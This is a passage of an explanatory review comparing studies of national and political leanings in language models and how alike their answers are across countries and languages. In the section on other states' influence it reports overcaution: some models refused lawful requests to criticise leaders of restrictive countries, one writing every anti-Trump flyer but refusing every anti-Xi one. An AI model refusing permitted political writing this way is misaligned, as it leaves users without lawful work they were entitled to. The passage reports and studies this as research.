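| Baichuan 2 | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 4 | France, US, US | −0.73 to −0.15 | −2.77 to −0.96 | −2.04 to −0.72 |

Qwen's base model was close to indifferent, but after post-training it favoured China by about 18 to 1. Of the seven model families, all but Yi moved towards their developer's side, with Chinese models becoming more favourable to China and Western models less favourable.

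Six out of seven is weak evidence, because a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight if each model had moved at random. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a stronger result (p = 0.032), but Qwen contributes more than a third of the total. Qwen is also the only Chinese model that ended up clearly in favour of China. The final scores for GLM and Baichuan are close to zero, and Yi's is negative.

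Another problem is that the forced choice works only if the model was going to answer A or B, which Bladon and Bent call compliance. Mistral's base model gave the two letters a combined probability of 0.04%, so its score reflects very little of what it might have written. The post-trained Mistral reached only 9% in English. GLM and Yi had similarly low compliance at first because they open their answers with a line break or a bracket. Once Bladon and Bent supplied that first character, both models chose a letter almost every time. Without this correction, Yi would have appeared to move towards China like the other Chinese models.

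In a further check, the post-trained models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing. For six of the seven, the result was in the same direction as before. But Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and the answer letters it wrote favoured China hardly more often than the other country. The +2.91, the most striking number in the paper, therefore measures Qwen when it has to answer instantly, which isn't how people normally use a chatbot.

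Two other checks suggest that Qwen's preference is real, though smaller than the headline number. Instructing Qwen to be neutral removed only about half of it. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and Bretherland least. Its training data can't have included news about either, so it was responding to the sound of the names.

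### How far the two papers conflict

The titles contradict each other much more than the measurements do. Waight and colleagues compared the same model's answers in two languages, mostly about leaders and institutions. In their main comparison, Bladon and Bent tested models in English before and after post-training, using incidents in which either country could be the aggressor. A model can learn to favor its maker's side in post-training and also answer differently in different languages because of its training text.

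In Bladon and Bent's data, all seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81 log-odds. If the direction were random, all seven gaps would fall in the same direction only one time in 64. Post-training widened the gap in some model families and narrowed or reversed it in others, with no statistically detectable change on average. So the gap seems to exist before post-training, as Waight and colleagues would predict.

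This evidence is suggestive at best. Most of the base models' shifts were small, with a median of 0.22, which changes the odds by about a quarter. Bladon and Bent also had Claude translate the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so a prompt that reads like Xinhua makes it more likely to write something Xinhua might print.

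The papers do conflict on whether web text gives a model a national preference. Qwen's base model is the best evidence that it doesn't. Bladon and Bent say that Alibaba trained it mainly on Chinese-language data, yet it took no side in English. That result counts against any theory that Chinese text automatically produces a pro-China model.

But a model that shows no preference when choosing between A and B may still show one when writing a paragraph about Xi Jinping. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may bring out a preference that their test couldn't detect in the base model. Their scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where Chinese models' preferences are strongest. In the Llama experiment, all the versions had the same post-training, so only the additional Chinese text can explain why their answers differed. Ceron and colleagues also found that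 base models' political stances already resemble those in their training data, which supports the role of pre-training.

Most plausibly, the training text causes at least part of the language gap, and post-training causes much of the lean towards the developer's side. "It's the humans" also overstates what the paper shows about intent. Bladon and Bent can't say which part of post-training matters, or whether any developer meant to create a national preference. The preference could be a side effect of training a model to be helpful or harmless.

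Nobody has measured how the two influences compare in a large commercial model. The obvious experiment would be to ask the base and post-trained versions of the same model the *Nature* paper's questions in both languages. Bladon and Bent tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a test of ChatGPT or Claude would need OpenAI or Anthropic to cooperate.

### What a model's nationality leaves out

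An American model can repeat the Chinese government's account without anyone intending it. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that there is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models. Either way, the user can't see where the account came from, which Waight and colleagues call laundering. A reader of the *People's Daily* knows who publishes it, but the same sentence from ChatGPT comes without a source and from a company with no apparent reason to flatter the Communist Party.

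Other states can also influence what American models refuse to write. Osmonbekov describes a test in which the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, asked ten models to write criticism of political leaders. The models came from six companies, including DeepSeek, and their results varied widely.

On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about leaders of countries that restrict political speech, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of those about leaders of freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers that the testers requested against Donald Trump and refused all five against Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests. The testers were in Australia, where all of these flyers are legal.

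Official wording also appears in routine work. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted Chinese government terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Models can also pick up state-aligned claims through web search. In a test by the Global Disinformation Index, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites on poorly covered topics (GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026)).

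A model's nationality still matters a great deal. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts, in both Chinese and English. Someone who uses DeepSeek in Chinese would therefore get a different account by asking ChatGPT in Chinese. But the difference would probably be larger in English, so the number of countries whose models a person consults is a poor measure of how many accounts that person gets.

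The language gap also means that one model can give different accounts in different languages. A test in one language would therefore understate within-source diversity, but only people who ask in both languages benefit from it. Ahmed and colleagues worry most about Chinese speakers abroad, who tend to avoid mainland news and may assume that an American chatbot is free of mainland censorship. They have no data on how this group uses chatbots. As a possible remedy, they tested writing the prompt in English and requesting the answer in Chinese, which reduced the bias in most models but didn't eliminate it.

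## Political figures and disputed history described by models from different countries

Anyone who describes a politician has to choose which deeds to mention and how warmly to present them. Researchers at Ghent University, some of whom also worked on the study of refusals about 2,371 people, used such descriptions to compare the politics of 19 models from eight countries. Their paper, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as a preprint in 2024. A later study gave Chinese and Western models a political questionnaire and found them almost indistinguishable. The two studies asked about different things and compared the answers in different ways, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

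### Describing 3,991 people in six languages

Buyl and colleagues chose 3,991 people from a database of famous figures. More than half are politicians or soldiers, and all have Wikipedia pages in the six official UN languages. In late 2024 the team asked each model about each person, in every official UN language the model supports.

Researchers first ask a model to describe a person, without hinting that they are studying its opinions. Then, in a new conversation, they ask the same model to rate how its description portrays the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. In an example from Buyl and colleagues' 2024 preprint, Claude described Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets in 2013, and rated its description as neutral. This indirect method is closer to ordinary use than a political test, since people often ask chatbots who someone is.

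To find out which values the models differ on, the team used 61 tags for causes that a person supports or opposes, such as human rights, nationalisation or the European Union. A language model assigned the tags from Wikipedia summaries, and nobody checked them systematically. The team then averaged the ratings for people with the same tag.

- Western models were relatively warm towards people known for supporting human rights, equality, minority groups and peace. They were cooler towards people associated with Marxism, nationalisation and the Soviet Union or Russia.
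- Chinese models stood out for their harshness towards critics of China.
- Russian models were warmer towards anti-imperialists, defenders of traditional morality, and people who favour Russia or the Soviet Union.
- The two models from Arab countries, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, differed most from the rest. They were cooler towards the human rights and equality figures that Western models favoured.

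The language of the question had similar effects. Answers in Chinese were more favourable to supporters of China, and answers in Russian were more critical of the West. English, French and Spanish answers closely resembled one another.

The gap was widest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were much more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

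### What the ratings can and can't show

These findings are all relative. Before comparing the groups, Buyl and colleagues subtracted what the groups had in common:

relative score = a − (average for the tag) − (average for the group − overall average)

Here a is a group's average rating of the people with one tag. Suppose there are only two groups and two tags. Group A rates human rights figures at 0.8 and nationalisers at 0.6, while group B rates them at 0.7 and 0.6. The formula gives nationalisers a score of +0.025 for group B and −0.025 for group A, although both groups rated them identically. With 61 tags the distortion is much smaller, but a group that rates several related causes lower than other groups do will still appear slightly more favourable towards every other cause.

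The regional comparison also mixes country with language, because it averages each model over all the languages it supports. The three Russian models support only Russian and English, so half of the combinations of model and language in their group are Russian, compared with little more than a tenth in the Western group. Some of the apparent influence of Russian developers may therefore come from the Russian language, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate.

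Each model also rates its own descriptions. Two models could write the same paragraph about Fidel Castro and rate it differently, and the study would count this as a difference between them. The ratings therefore don't show how different the descriptions would look to a reader. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

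The study also provides little evidence about censorship. To make sure that the model was describing the right person, the team discarded descriptions that didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary. This check would presumably have removed an answer as wrong as the one that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist. The remaining descriptions are recognisable and differ mostly in tone and emphasis.

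People can find some of this political variation without using a foreign model, because models from the same country also differ. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures and xAI's Grok the most favourable to people who stand for national sovereignty and self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, perhaps because Alibaba wants foreign customers.

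### Leaders of democracies and autocracies

A simpler way to compare models is to ask them directly about current leaders. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, did this for the leaders of 197 countries. They adapted 39 questions from opinion polls, such as whether the model approves of a leader's handling of the economy and whether thinking about the leader evokes fear. They asked each question in English and Mandarin, then converted the answers into a score from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable).

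The table shows how much higher each model rated democratic leaders than authoritarian ones, on average.

| Model | Developer's country | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | US | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
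| Ministral 8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In English, both Chinese models preferred democratic leaders by a wider margin than four of the five American models did. The language mattered more than the developer's country. In Mandarin, the preference shrank for six of the eight models and almost disappeared for DeepSeek and the French model. Claude and Grok refused many of the questions, so their figures are less reliable.

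Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that all eight models were more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin, but most also gave democratic leaders higher scores in Mandarin. Gemini's average score for democratic leaders rose from about −0.01 to 0.21. Part of the shift therefore applies to leaders in general. Some of the questions also don't measure approval of a political system, since someone who loathes a dictator may still agree that the dictator "can get things done".

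The team also asked each model to name role models of 222 nationalities. More than a third of the answers were political figures. Of these, 36% were authoritarian when the prompt was in English and 42% when it was in Mandarin, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. Again, the developer's country was a poor predictor of the results, since DeepSeek had the lowest authoritarian share in English and the French model the highest. The models may have treated "role model" as meaning someone famous, because adding a definition that stressed good conduct reduced but didn't eliminate the authoritarian figures.

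### Chinese and Western models on Swiss politics

The best evidence that models from different countries share the same politics comes from Switzerland. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models from five countries, including China and the United States, the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates. One question is whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The models could answer yes, rather yes, rather no or no, which count as 100, 75, 25 and 0. Barmettler compared the answers with those of 184 members of parliament, using this formula:

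agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

All 66 models fell within one small area left of the parliament's centre. Agreement among the leading models of 19 families averaged 92.3%, compared with 88.6% among politicians of the same party. A model's country of origin made no detectable difference. Barmettler calls this a "diversity illusion" because the many models on the market share one political position.

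The percentages make the models look more alike than they are, because squaring the differences makes small disagreements count for very little. If one model always answered "yes" and another always answered "rather yes", their agreement would be 94%. But the comparison with politicians uses the same scale, so the models do seem more alike than members of the same party.

This may not apply beyond the questionnaire. Barmettler also showed leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked for a yes or no vote. Eight models answered often enough to analyse, and they were much less alike. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 98% of the time and Grok only 60%. Some of GPT-5.4's agreement may come from the results being in its training data. Grok voted yes on three proposals and France's Mistral on eight, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar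 rates.

The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but on the referendums most were closest to centre and centre-right parties. Barmettler suggests that models may support progressive principles but give more cautious answers when a bill has costs. Because left-wing parties tend to propose changes, a model that rejects change will look less left-wing. That explanation fits Grok and Mistral well, but it has little to do with where a developer is based.

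### Why the studies reach opposite conclusions

The choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. Chinese regulators have little reason to care how a chatbot answers questions about the Swiss minimum wage, so a test of Swiss politics is unlikely to reveal their influence. A study from Qatar, *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026), shows the effect of question choice clearly because it tested the same models in the same format on China and other subjects. It covered nine models and 24 issues, using three wordings for each issue and counting the majority answer.

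All nine models took the same side on 11 issues. They all said, for example, that the Palestinians are oppressed, that American foreign policy is imperialist and that Ukraine is justified in its war with Russia. Only DeepSeek, the one Chinese model, said that China respects minority rights, that it isn't violating human rights in Xinjiang, and that its claims in the South China Sea are justified.

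DeepSeek and GPT-5 took the same side on 18 of the 24 issues, or 75%. They disagreed on all five issues about China and on only one of the other 19, the dispute between Japan and Russia over the Kuril Islands. The agreement rate therefore depends on how many China issues a study includes. Without them, it would have been 95%.

The French model that Alali and colleagues tested, a small version of Mistral, disagreed with GPT-5 on seven issues, one more than DeepSeek did. But its answers reversed on 11 issues when the researchers reworded the question, which suggests that few of its disagreements with GPT-5 reflect a French point of view. The study included one Chinese model, one French model and seven American ones, so it can't show how Chinese or European models behave in general.

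The answer format also affects the results. Alali and colleagues asked which side is "justified" in disputes over the Aegean islands or Kashmir, and often put the two countries in brackets after the question, so it is hardly surprising that models nearly always took a side. On Kashmir, eight models chose India, but seven of them switched for at least one wording. If they had been able to write a few paragraphs about the dispute's history, they might have shown no preference. The forced-choice country scenarios of Bladon and Bent have the same weakness.

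Findings also conflict because researchers compare the models' answers with different things. Buyl and colleagues remove what all the models share and examine the remaining differences. Barmettler compares the differences between models with the much larger differences between Swiss politicians. From the same answers, one researcher could easily conclude that models differ by country and another that they are nearly identical.

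In some tests, models show little agreement with the governments of their developers' countries. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had four models vote as delegates on 5,602 UN General Assembly resolutions from 1946 to 2012. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen agreed with China's real votes less often than chance would predict. When the researchers ranked 200 delegations by how well their votes matched Gemini's, the United States came 181st. Most models agreed most closely with Latin American and African countries, possibly because these countries support most resolutions. The same four models' summaries of news reports were mostly neutral.

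The same models can rank differently on the same test when it is given in another language. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire with an economic and a social scale, in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten possible pairs of models on each scale, though some of those models had nearly equal scores to begin with. Rewording the questions or using another questionnaire changed the size and sometimes the direction of the shifts. However, an earlier study that they cite found very few differences among five Western European languages.

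These studies suggest that models from different countries differ most on subjects that matter to their own governments, especially when people ask in the country's language. On other subjects, the differences between countries are often no larger than those between two companies in the same country, or between two wordings of the same question.

### Choosing between national accounts of the past

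For history, a more direct test is to give a model two countries' accounts of an event and ask which is right. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, collected 109 events, mostly from the Cold War and the Sino-Soviet split, but also including the Opium Wars and the recent US-China trade war. For each event, they wrote a neutral summary and two opposing accounts, each giving the view of a different country (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union or China). The models could choose either account, call both equally correct, or call both incorrect or misleading.

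One of the events is the Greek Civil War of 1946 to 1949. The American account describes American aid as a defence of Greek democracy against the spread of communism. The Soviet account describes a "popular movement" for self-determination that faced interference from "certain Western powers". It doesn't name the United States or mention communism, although the neutral summary identifies the rebels as the army of the Greek Communist Party.

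A reader of both accounts could establish that outside powers helped the Greek government, because each side admits or alleges it. The accounts disagree about whether the rebels represented the Greek people, and neither offers evidence. Both omit that communist Yugoslavia, Albania and Bulgaria supported the rebels. That support weakens the Soviet complaint about foreign interference, but even a reader of both accounts would have to learn about it elsewhere.

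The table shows how the four models chose in the 14 disputes between the United States and China when country names were left out. The last two columns show how often they rejected both accounts after the researchers added country names, first correctly and then swapped.

| Model | American account | Chinese account | Both equally correct | Both wrong, true names | Both wrong, swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
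| GPT-4o mini (US) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 7% | 43% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 (China) | 31% | 21% | 38% | 0% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% | 24% | 43% | 26% | 76% |

The models didn't consistently favor their own countries. Russia's GigaChat chose the American account almost as often as GPT-4o mini did. In disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union, it chose the American side 64% of the time. China's Qwen and America's Llama behaved almost identically.

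The test can't establish whether the preference for American accounts, which Salnikov and colleagues call a bias, is one. One account may be better supported than the other, and a good historian wouldn't choose each country half of the time. The wording of the accounts could also affect the results. Salnikov and colleagues drafted some of them with Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini before revising them, so the "Chinese" view of an event may have come from an American model. With only 14 disputes, each one accounts for about seven percentage points of the result.

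The names were swapped to test whether models respond to the country or to the content. A model that responded only to content would have chosen the same account after the swap, while one that responded only to names would have switched to the other. Instead, most models became much more likely to reject both accounts, probably because a defence of Chinese policy made little sense as the American view. So the names do affect the models' answers, but the test doesn't show that the models favour a country regardless of the view attributed to it.

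Adding a sentence that told the models to give an unbiased answer that didn't rely on stereotypes made little difference. With it, GPT-4o mini chose the American account 83% of the time, up from 81%, and GigaChat chose it 67% of the time, down from 71%. The instruction may be too vague to help, since a model that treats the American account as correct wouldn't classify that choice as a stereotype.

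When the researchers told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese account at least 93% of the time. A single model can take either side, so its answers can be much more varied than its defaults suggest. A user could get the Chinese case from ChatGPT without using a Chinese model, but would have to know that a Chinese case exists. The answers a model gives as an imagined patriot may also differ from the Chinese government's own account.

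The language of the question had little consistent effect in this test. Qwen chose the American account more often in Chinese than in English, for seven of the 14 disputes instead of four. That seems to conflict with the language gap that Waight and colleagues found, and with Alali and colleagues' results. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models Alali and colleagues tested reversed their positions between the two languages 37% of the time. For example, GPT-4o mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when the question was in Greek and with Turkey when it was in Turkish.

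The most likely explanation is that Salnikov and colleagues' prompts already contain both accounts. A model relies less on what it learned in training when it judges two texts it has been given than when it writes its own account. If so, giving a chatbot both sides of a dispute might reduce the effect of language, which would be more useful than asking it to be unbiased.

### The Arab Spring in nine models

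Alali and colleagues asked nine models whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 and spread across the Arab world. The models disagreed more on this than on any other issue. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek said yes, while GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Llama and Mistral said no. The developers' countries don't explain the division, because OpenAI's four models split evenly and DeepSeek, the Chinese model, gave the same answer as most of the large American ones.

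In one example printed by Alali and colleagues, GPT-5's answer changed from yes to no when they put a short counterargument before the question.

| | GPT-5's "yes" | GPT-5's "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Role of democracy | the main driver | a prominent demand, but mostly a means to other ends |
| Grievances mentioned | unemployment, corruption, rising prices | unemployment, corruption, police brutality, daily humiliations |
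| Evidence given | slogans about freedom, dignity and the fall of the regime | Mohamed Bouazizi's self-immolation in Tunisia; the slogan "bread, freedom, social justice" |
| Left out | police brutality; Bouazizi | rising prices; differences between countries |

The two answers agree on nearly all the facts. In both, protesters demanded freedom and accountable government, and were angry about corruption and unemployment. The answers differ on whether people wanted democracy for its own sake or as a way to get dignity and a decent living. Neither includes a source or any explanation of how anyone could know. Surveys that asked protesters for their reasons would be the obvious evidence.

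A reader of both answers could therefore be fairly confident about what the protesters demanded and complained about, and would learn a few facts that one answer or the other omits. The reader could also see that the disagreement is over interpretation. Someone who saw only the nine verdicts would know that five models said yes and four said no, but not why. The verdicts are also unstable, since every model except Grok reversed its position under at least one of the researchers' four other ways of asking, and DeepSeek did so under three.

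Eight models answered that China is violating human rights in Xinjiang. DeepSeek answered that China follows the rule of law, that its measures promote stability and development, and that allegations of abuse are "unfounded and often politically motivated". Its answer didn't mention detention. When the researchers began with a short argument against China's policies, DeepSeek's answer added that the measures counter extremism but took the same position.

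DeepSeek's answer about Xinjiang contains almost nothing that a reader could check, so it adds the Chinese government's position to the other eight answers but no new facts. Alali and colleagues describe DeepSeek as consistently supporting the Chinese government, but by their own count its position on Xinjiang changed under two of the four alternative ways of asking. A user who asks again in a different way might therefore get a more informative answer.

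### Should models disagree openly?

Buyl and colleagues think governments shouldn't try to make models neutral. They don't call the models biased, because that would imply there is a neutral position to deviate from. De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". A model that presents several viewpoints still has to emphasise some more than others, and people from different cultures will disagree about whether the emphasis is fair. A government that enforces neutrality therefore has to enforce its own definition, which makes such a rule easy to abuse. Critics of the American order on "woke AI" make the same complaint.

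Buyl and colleagues offer an alternative based on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's "agonistic pluralism", in which a healthy democracy lets opposing views compete openly instead of suppressing political differences. On this view, it is good that models differ. The researchers want regulators to prevent monopolies and to make developers disclose the design choices that affect a model's ideology. They also suggest that governments may want to support home-grown models that better reflect local views. De Bie compares this with journalism, which can't be free of values either, so liberal democracies protect the freedom of newspapers instead of requiring them all to be neutral.

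This argument, like the complaints about Western tests of Chinese models, is persuasive for questions of value but much weaker for questions of fact. A reader may well benefit from models that weigh economic growth against equality differently, but a model that leaves out the detentions in Xinjiang isn't contributing a viewpoint in any useful sense. Buyl and colleagues' ratings can't separate the two cases, because a description can be rated more positive for using kinder adjectives or for omitting a crime.

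Unlike newspapers in a free country, which disagree because their owners and journalists do, Chinese models differ from Western ones on Tibet partly because Chinese law restricts their output. This weakens the comparison with the press. If developers everywhere had the freedom De Bie wants, some of the disagreement he and his colleagues value might disappear. The range of views across today's models is therefore not a good measure of how free their developers are.

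Newspaper readers can also usually tell what kind of paper they are reading and pick up a rival one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that this is harder with a multilingual chatbot. People who use it in French don't see what it tells people in English, so they can't complain about the difference or switch to another product. Competition between companies doesn't solve this, since the same company gives the different accounts under the same name.

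Barmettler's results suggest that models may disagree little on ordinary domestic policy. If competing models all gave the same answers, preventing a monopoly would not increase political variety. The models' votes in Barmettler's referendum tests suggest that they aren't quite that uniform, but a model that votes no on almost everything adds little useful variety.

Buyl and colleagues' most practical proposal is a public dashboard where people could look up the ideological positions of different models. It would help readers recognise an unfamiliar slant without requiring anyone to define neutrality. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues often saw models change rank between languages, so the dashboard would need a separate ranking for each language.

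## How alike models from different countries are on ordinary questions

Most questions people ask chatbots have nothing to do with any government. Waight and colleagues found little about Chinese politics even in WildChat's Chinese-language conversations. People ask for things like product descriptions, explanations and ideas for a birthday speech. A second model from another country might widen their choice here too, if its different developers and training text led to different answers. Several recent studies have measured how alike models' answers are, and they differ mostly in what they compare those answers with.

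### A hundred open-ended questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took about 26,000 English questions from WildChat that have many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these questions and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered every question 50 times.

To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, a program that converts a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two answers with vectors x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

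similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

For 79% of the combinations of model and question, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. On this measure, China's DeepSeek-V3 was about as similar to GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI (0.81), as it was to Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba (0.82).

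One request was for two or three sentences about a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Some overlap was inevitable because the request included "iPhone" and "bold", but both models also used "elevate", which wasn't in the request.

### Why answers to one question always look similar

Jiang and colleagues also scored random pairs of answers and got scores between 0.1 and 0.2, far below the score of 0.81. They describe these pairs only as a reference for the scale, because the two answers usually respond to different questions.

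Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a fairer comparison needs two answers to the same question, because these share a topic, a language, a rough length and a level of formality even when their ideas differ. They picked out pairs of the original answers from 43 of the models that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program did. The similarity between DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's answers is therefore about 0.1 higher than one would expect from two different ideas on the same subject.

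Embedding scores exaggerate how much models repeat ideas, but the remaining effect is considerable. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of the pairs from a single model scored that high, even with a setting meant to make the output more varied.

The metaphors are easier to judge because one can count them. About 90% of the 43 models' answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the figure doesn't show that models are less inventive than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for a small pilot, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

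They also found that changing the prompt can make answers more varied, which is useful to anyone with only one chatbot. When they told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the answers spread out more and the most common idea appeared less often, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

### Models and people in 13 languages

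Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared models' answers with human answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They gave 23 downloadable models 390 questions from the collection in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers. The models belong to five families: Qwen3 from China, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 from the United States, Mistral from France and Aya Expanse from Canada.

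The average similarity was 0.657 between two people's answers, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. Models' answers were more alike than people's in all ten pairings of model families and in 245 of the 253 pairs of individual models. The eight exceptions all involved the smallest Gemma or Qwen model, which often produced gibberish in languages other than English, and gibberish has low similarity to other answers.

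In 12 of the 13 languages, the models were more alike than the people. The exception was Basque, probably at least partly because small models produced incoherent output in it. The better a model could translate into a language, the more repetitive its answers in that language were. This held even after Davey and colleagues removed the cases in which a model often answered in the wrong language. Better models for small languages may therefore bring more uniform answers, though the study can't show that one causes the other.

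These results are more encouraging than the title suggests for someone who switches models. Asking a second model instead of repeating the question closes about half of the gap in variety between one model's answers and different people's answers. The gibberish somewhat inflates that gain by lowering the average similarity between models.

The comparison with people also has a weakness, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues showed that length doesn't explain why one model's answers are more alike than different people's, but they didn't check whether the same is true of answers from different models.

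Models from different countries also write similar stories when the material is plainly cultural. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen write roughly 13,000 short stories from 414 proverbs, using 15 languages. The four models' stories were very similar in meaning. When a model was given the same proverb in another language, the lesson mostly stayed the same, but which characters held power and took action changed.

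### Comparing models with themselves

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (November 2026), Qiu, Hu and colleagues address Schaeffer and colleagues' point about shared topics by comparing how much answers differ between models with how much one model's repeated answers differ. Both differences are measured on answers to the same question, so the shared topic and register affect both equally.

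They collected at least 30 answers to each of 279 questions from 18 Chinese and American models, and measured the distance between answers in 25 ways. For each measure, they calculated a normalised score:

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

The random distance is the average distance between pairs of answers drawn from all the questions and models. If N is 1, asking a second model adds no more variety than asking the first one again. If N is 0, two models' answers to the same question are as far apart as random pairs.

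| What the measure compares | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning, by embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Information, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Type of closing line | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

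For overall meaning, N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.905. Embeddings give the highest score of all 25 measures, so a study that uses only embeddings will find more similarity between models than it would with any of the other 24. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are similar in meaning but worded differently.

Many of the differences, such as a different closing line, won't matter to someone who wants to learn something. The sentence-by-sentence measure is the most relevant one. When annotators rated 90 pairs of answers, it also matched their judgments of meaning better than embeddings did. Its score of 0.805 is still high, so asking a second model adds only modestly more information than asking the first model again.

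The normalised score (N) only partly solves the problem it was meant to solve, because most random pairs are answers to different questions. If the random distance were 0.3 instead of 0.895, the same two embedding distances would give an N of about 0.62. Qiu and colleagues recommend using N only to rank the measures. They also report the raw distances, which show that switching models increases the distance in overall meaning by about three quarters, from a low starting point.

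How much models' answers have converged over time also depends on the questions. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to compare answers from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between different companies' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when the models were asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on Jiang and colleagues' 100 questions.

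Qiu and colleagues followed five Chinese and American model families from 2024 to 2026 and also found that the embedding distance between models fell, by 10%. But the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. Individual models became more repetitive on most measures. If that continues, asking the same model again will become less useful, which will make asking a different one more useful by comparison.

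### From 1.7 million responses to a diversity score

Similarity scores don't show how many different facts a reader could learn. Wright and colleagues counted claims instead, for 27 systems from OpenAI and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Their 155 topics include general ones, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They worked in four steps:

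1. They put 200 differently worded English prompts about each topic to each system, with and without retrieval, which produced 1.7 million responses.
2. A Llama model broke the responses into single claims, three sentences at a time. This gave about 70 million claims.
3. Another program put two claims in the same cluster if each implied the other.
4. For each system and topic, they calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity of the clusters, the effective number of claims described earlier.

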